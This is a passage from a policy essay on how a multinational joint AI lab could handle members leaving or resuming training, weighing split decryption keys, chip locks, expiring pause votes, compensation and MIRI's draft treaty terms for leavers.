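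In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and South Korea, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports that they agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure such as ports and energy systems, and planned five working groups. But the declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system of export controls, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The signatories could use the working groups to plan an embargo against a country that broke away from a joint lab, but none of them would have to take part.

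Pax Silica may do more to discourage rival bodies than to punish members that leave a joint lab. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a related American statement on AI. The draft said a government could not combine the Pax Silica declaration with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. Brookings notes that the wording could equally cover a project among American allies. The State Department would not comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent, so the draft is only weak evidence of policy. But if Washington adopted this policy, it would raise c, the cost of a new forum, for any group that left a joint lab without the United States.

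Alliances between middle powers are much smaller. In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere announced a partnership with Germany's Aleph Alpha, and the Schwarz Group, a German retailer, committed $600 million in future financing (Goldman 2026, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*). The five American companies that Brookings counts spend about that much on capital projects every eight hours. By September the two developers had agreed to merge if regulators approved (Potter 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). That month, Canada's government was presenting its alliance with Germany as an achievement of its AI policy (Hogg 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*).

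Canada also works with the companies it might later want to restrain. In November it signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to a "common responsibility" to build safe, widely available AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes the country's approach as building some capacity at home and joining a different coalition for each issue.

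These governments are keeping several options open, but their efforts don't amount to preparation for a rival frontier lab. They could probably keep a useful lab running without the United States, especially for industry and public services, where Brookings thinks they have the best chance. If a dispute over training broke out today, most middle powers would probably stay and complain, or switch off any machines they hosted.

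### Locking up the weights and the computers

The designers of a joint lab could make it harder for members to leave with the model by dividing the key to its weights among them, as in the Forethought plan. To stop a majority that wants to resume training, the number of members needed to decrypt the weights must match the number needed to win the vote. In a lab of ten, the plan's two-thirds threshold rounds up to seven, so seven members who had just lost the vote could decrypt the weights and leave, while a threshold of eight would stop them.

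This arrangement would also create a new veto, because any three members could refuse to release the key. If the lab needed the key to restart a model after a shutdown, those members could cut off hospitals or companies that relied on the model. The arrangement would also do little for a majority that wanted to pause, because the weights are already readable on the blocker's chips while a model is training.

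Divided keys also become less useful over time, since the leavers can train a new model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in about 17 months the seven small groups of machines in the first row of the table, with 21 units in total, could match a run that needs all 100 units today. This assumes that the leavers have the more efficient methods, which they probably would if they had kept their engineers.

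Spreading the computers helps members who want a pause, since each can switch off its own. But an even spread, which best protects the lab against one powerful host, also makes a split easier when the majority wants to train. If each of the ten members hosted 10 units, any seven would have 70, and leaving would be worth 6 to them, compared with 2 for staying.

Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures in the notes to their draft treaty. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's large chip clusters. Chips could carry locks that stop them working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Or members could put the main datacentres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if a party withdrew.

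Each device reduces f for leavers but also gives somebody a veto over the whole lab. A government with a kill switch can use it in a budget dispute. If eight of ten members have to renew each licence, any three can stop all work by doing nothing. A third country that hosts the datacentres gains great power over much larger members, which might pressure or attack it in response. The technology is also uncertain. The same authors write that the security of current AI chips would probably not withstand a determined state, and the leaver here would be a state with the chips on its own soil.

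### Notice, outside training and compensation

A notice period gives the remaining members time to negotiate or secure the equipment. It is useful when a member leaves over money or staffing, but less useful when a majority wants to train immediately, because a group that has decided to race has little reason to wait a year first. Members who want to pause may also have to keep paying for a training run they think is unsafe until their notice expires. The remaining members could use that period to block the departure by refusing to settle its terms.

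A duty not to train outside the lab makes a pause more effective, since members can't resume training at home. It does little to restrain members that leave unless it still binds them afterwards. It also gives more power to whoever controls the lab's decisions, because a member that loses a vote can't do the work elsewhere. Brookings recommends a looser rule for a middle-power project, under which members could run national programmes and work with American or Chinese firms but could not divert shared assets. This seems better for a lab meant to catch up. A lab meant to be able to stop everyone would need the strict rule, and should expect harder fights over votes as a result.

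Members could also pay one another. If one country blocks a pause because it would lose money, the other nine can compensate it, much as ITER's partners compensated Japan for losing the reactor. Paying for consent to resume is harder, since three governments that fear a catastrophe would still face it after taking the money. If the three have more ordinary motives, the table suggests a rough price. A full resumption is worth 10 to the other seven. If the seven hold 91 units, they can get 8.1 by leaving, so they should pay no more than 1.9 for the objectors' agreement. If they hold only 21, their best alternative is to wait, which is worth 2, so they might pay up to 8. Buy-outs would therefore reward blocking most when the blockers have the computers, and a member might even vote for a pause in order to be paid to end it.

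### A pause that expires

The voting rule is easier to fix. The lab could let any three members order a 90-day pause and require six votes to extend it. After 90 days, at most four members could be stuck in a pause they opposed, and at most five could want a pause and be without one. Up to seven could be stuck under the original rule, and a group of four or five is less likely than a group of seven to hold enough of the computers to continue without the others.

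The draft by Scher and colleagues similarly lets the head of its technical body tighten certain limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it.

An expiring pause gives up some safety. Five members could let it end by withholding their votes, even if the other five had found a real danger. The rule would also have to prevent the same three members from ordering another pause on the same grounds the next day. And 90 days may be too short to find out whether a model is safe. But the minority would have guaranteed time to produce evidence, which is probably more useful than an indefinite veto that the majority can escape by leaving.

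The first vote is the part of the rule that helps a majority wanting to pause, because a single member could no longer block a short stop, as it could in a lab run by consensus. That member could still ignore the vote if it hosted the machines.

The founders might also provide for an interim side arrangement like the MPIA, so that willing members could continue a blocked function inside the lab. This would work for jobs such as auditing models or sharing computer time, which the others could safely sit out. It would work badly for dangerous training, because the three objectors would be exposed to a model that the seven had trained, whereas the United States loses nothing when two other countries arbitrate an appeal. Members who wanted a pause could use a side arrangement to stop their own work and inspect one another, but it would not bind the blocker. In either case, members would need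 permission to use the shared weights and machines, and if that required a vote of the whole lab, the blockers could veto it.

### MIRI's terms for outsiders and leavers

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to prevent superintelligence rather than a joint lab to build it. Their proposal is still useful here because it covers what happens to states that leave or refuse to join more fully than the lab proposals do.

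The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, which would act by consensus. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run between 10^22 and that limit. This is an extreme version of the ten-member rule, since either country could block a run in that range. If one did, the frustrated "majority" would be a single superpower with a very large number of chips.

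Once a training run has started, the draft lets the technical body order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities, but each council member can veto the body's decisions. Read literally, the draft would let China keep a Chinese training run going after the inspectors had become alarmed. Exempting pause orders from the veto for a fixed period could fix this.

Outsiders would first face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any party could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb datacentres to stop a state from building superintelligence. The draft justifies this as self-defence under the UN Charter, and parties would promise not to retaliate against one another for it. States that never joined would have made no such promise, and many would regard an attack before any harm had occurred as illegal. MIRI's companion essay, *The Coalition*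 (2025), compares the agreement to a wartime alliance, whose members have to defeat a threat because they can't rely on deterring it.

A party could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year, it would have to place its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under council-approved control or permanently disable them. After leaving, it could still face force if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms address the main weakness of an ordinary notice period, since a country that followed them would no longer have the hardware to race.

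They would bind a middle-sized country much more tightly than either superpower. The article on withdrawal does not take away the leaver's seat on the council. If the United States gave notice, it could apparently spend the notice year vetoing the arrangements for its own chips. It could also block a surprise inspection of its own sites, because inspections need consensus too. China could then respond only with sanctions or an attack on a nuclear-armed state. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, as the paper acknowledges, and the United States would be far harder to punish.

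The wartime comparison also shows how such a coalition is likely to break up. MIRI points out in its essay that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. The Western Allies and the Soviet Union agreed on who the enemy was while they were fighting it, but in a dispute over whether to resume training, the members disagree about whether a threat still exists. A member that has stopped believing in the threat will see the restrictions as a burden with no purpose.

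### Restarting a race, or escaping capture

The case against allowing a split is that it would end the temporary monopoly MacAskill wants a joint project to have. Scher and colleagues think six months separate the United States from China. If a breakaway group had a copy of the weights, the gap between the two halves of the lab would be almost nothing, because both would start with the same model and staff who had been trained together. Neither could then pause for even a few weeks without falling behind.

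The members who left to resume training would be the ones least worried about it, and they would no longer have to persuade the others. A split would also create another copy of the weights to protect and another group of people who could leak them.

The case for keeping a way out is that one country might take over the lab. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies partly because each member will fear being disempowered by the others and will therefore insist on checks. It also argues that the typical democratic leader is much less likely to want dictatorial power than a single leader picked at random might be. But checks mean little if the strongest member can ignore them and the others have no way to respond. The American order to Anthropic showed how quickly a government can cut foreigners off from a model on its territory, though it was not a takeover. At the Ottawa meeting, an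 advocate said that some staff at frontier companies did not consider the American government reliable and wanted middle powers to step in.

The two cases conflict because smaller members can credibly threaten to leave an abusive partner if they have computers, model weights and staff at home, but they would need the same resources to start a race.

A lab could ease the conflict by letting members withdraw their own contributions but not copy the model. A government that feared capture could shut down the chips it hosted and recall its people, as in the version of the Forethought plan where each founder can destroy its own share. That would weaken the lab without creating a second one. This works best when the members who leave are the ones who want to stop training. It doesn't hold back a majority that wants to train and includes the main host, because the host already has readable weights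 on its machines and could copy them despite the rule. If the host is the United States, the other members' remaining protection is that it still needs their memory chips and lithography machines for the next generation of computers.
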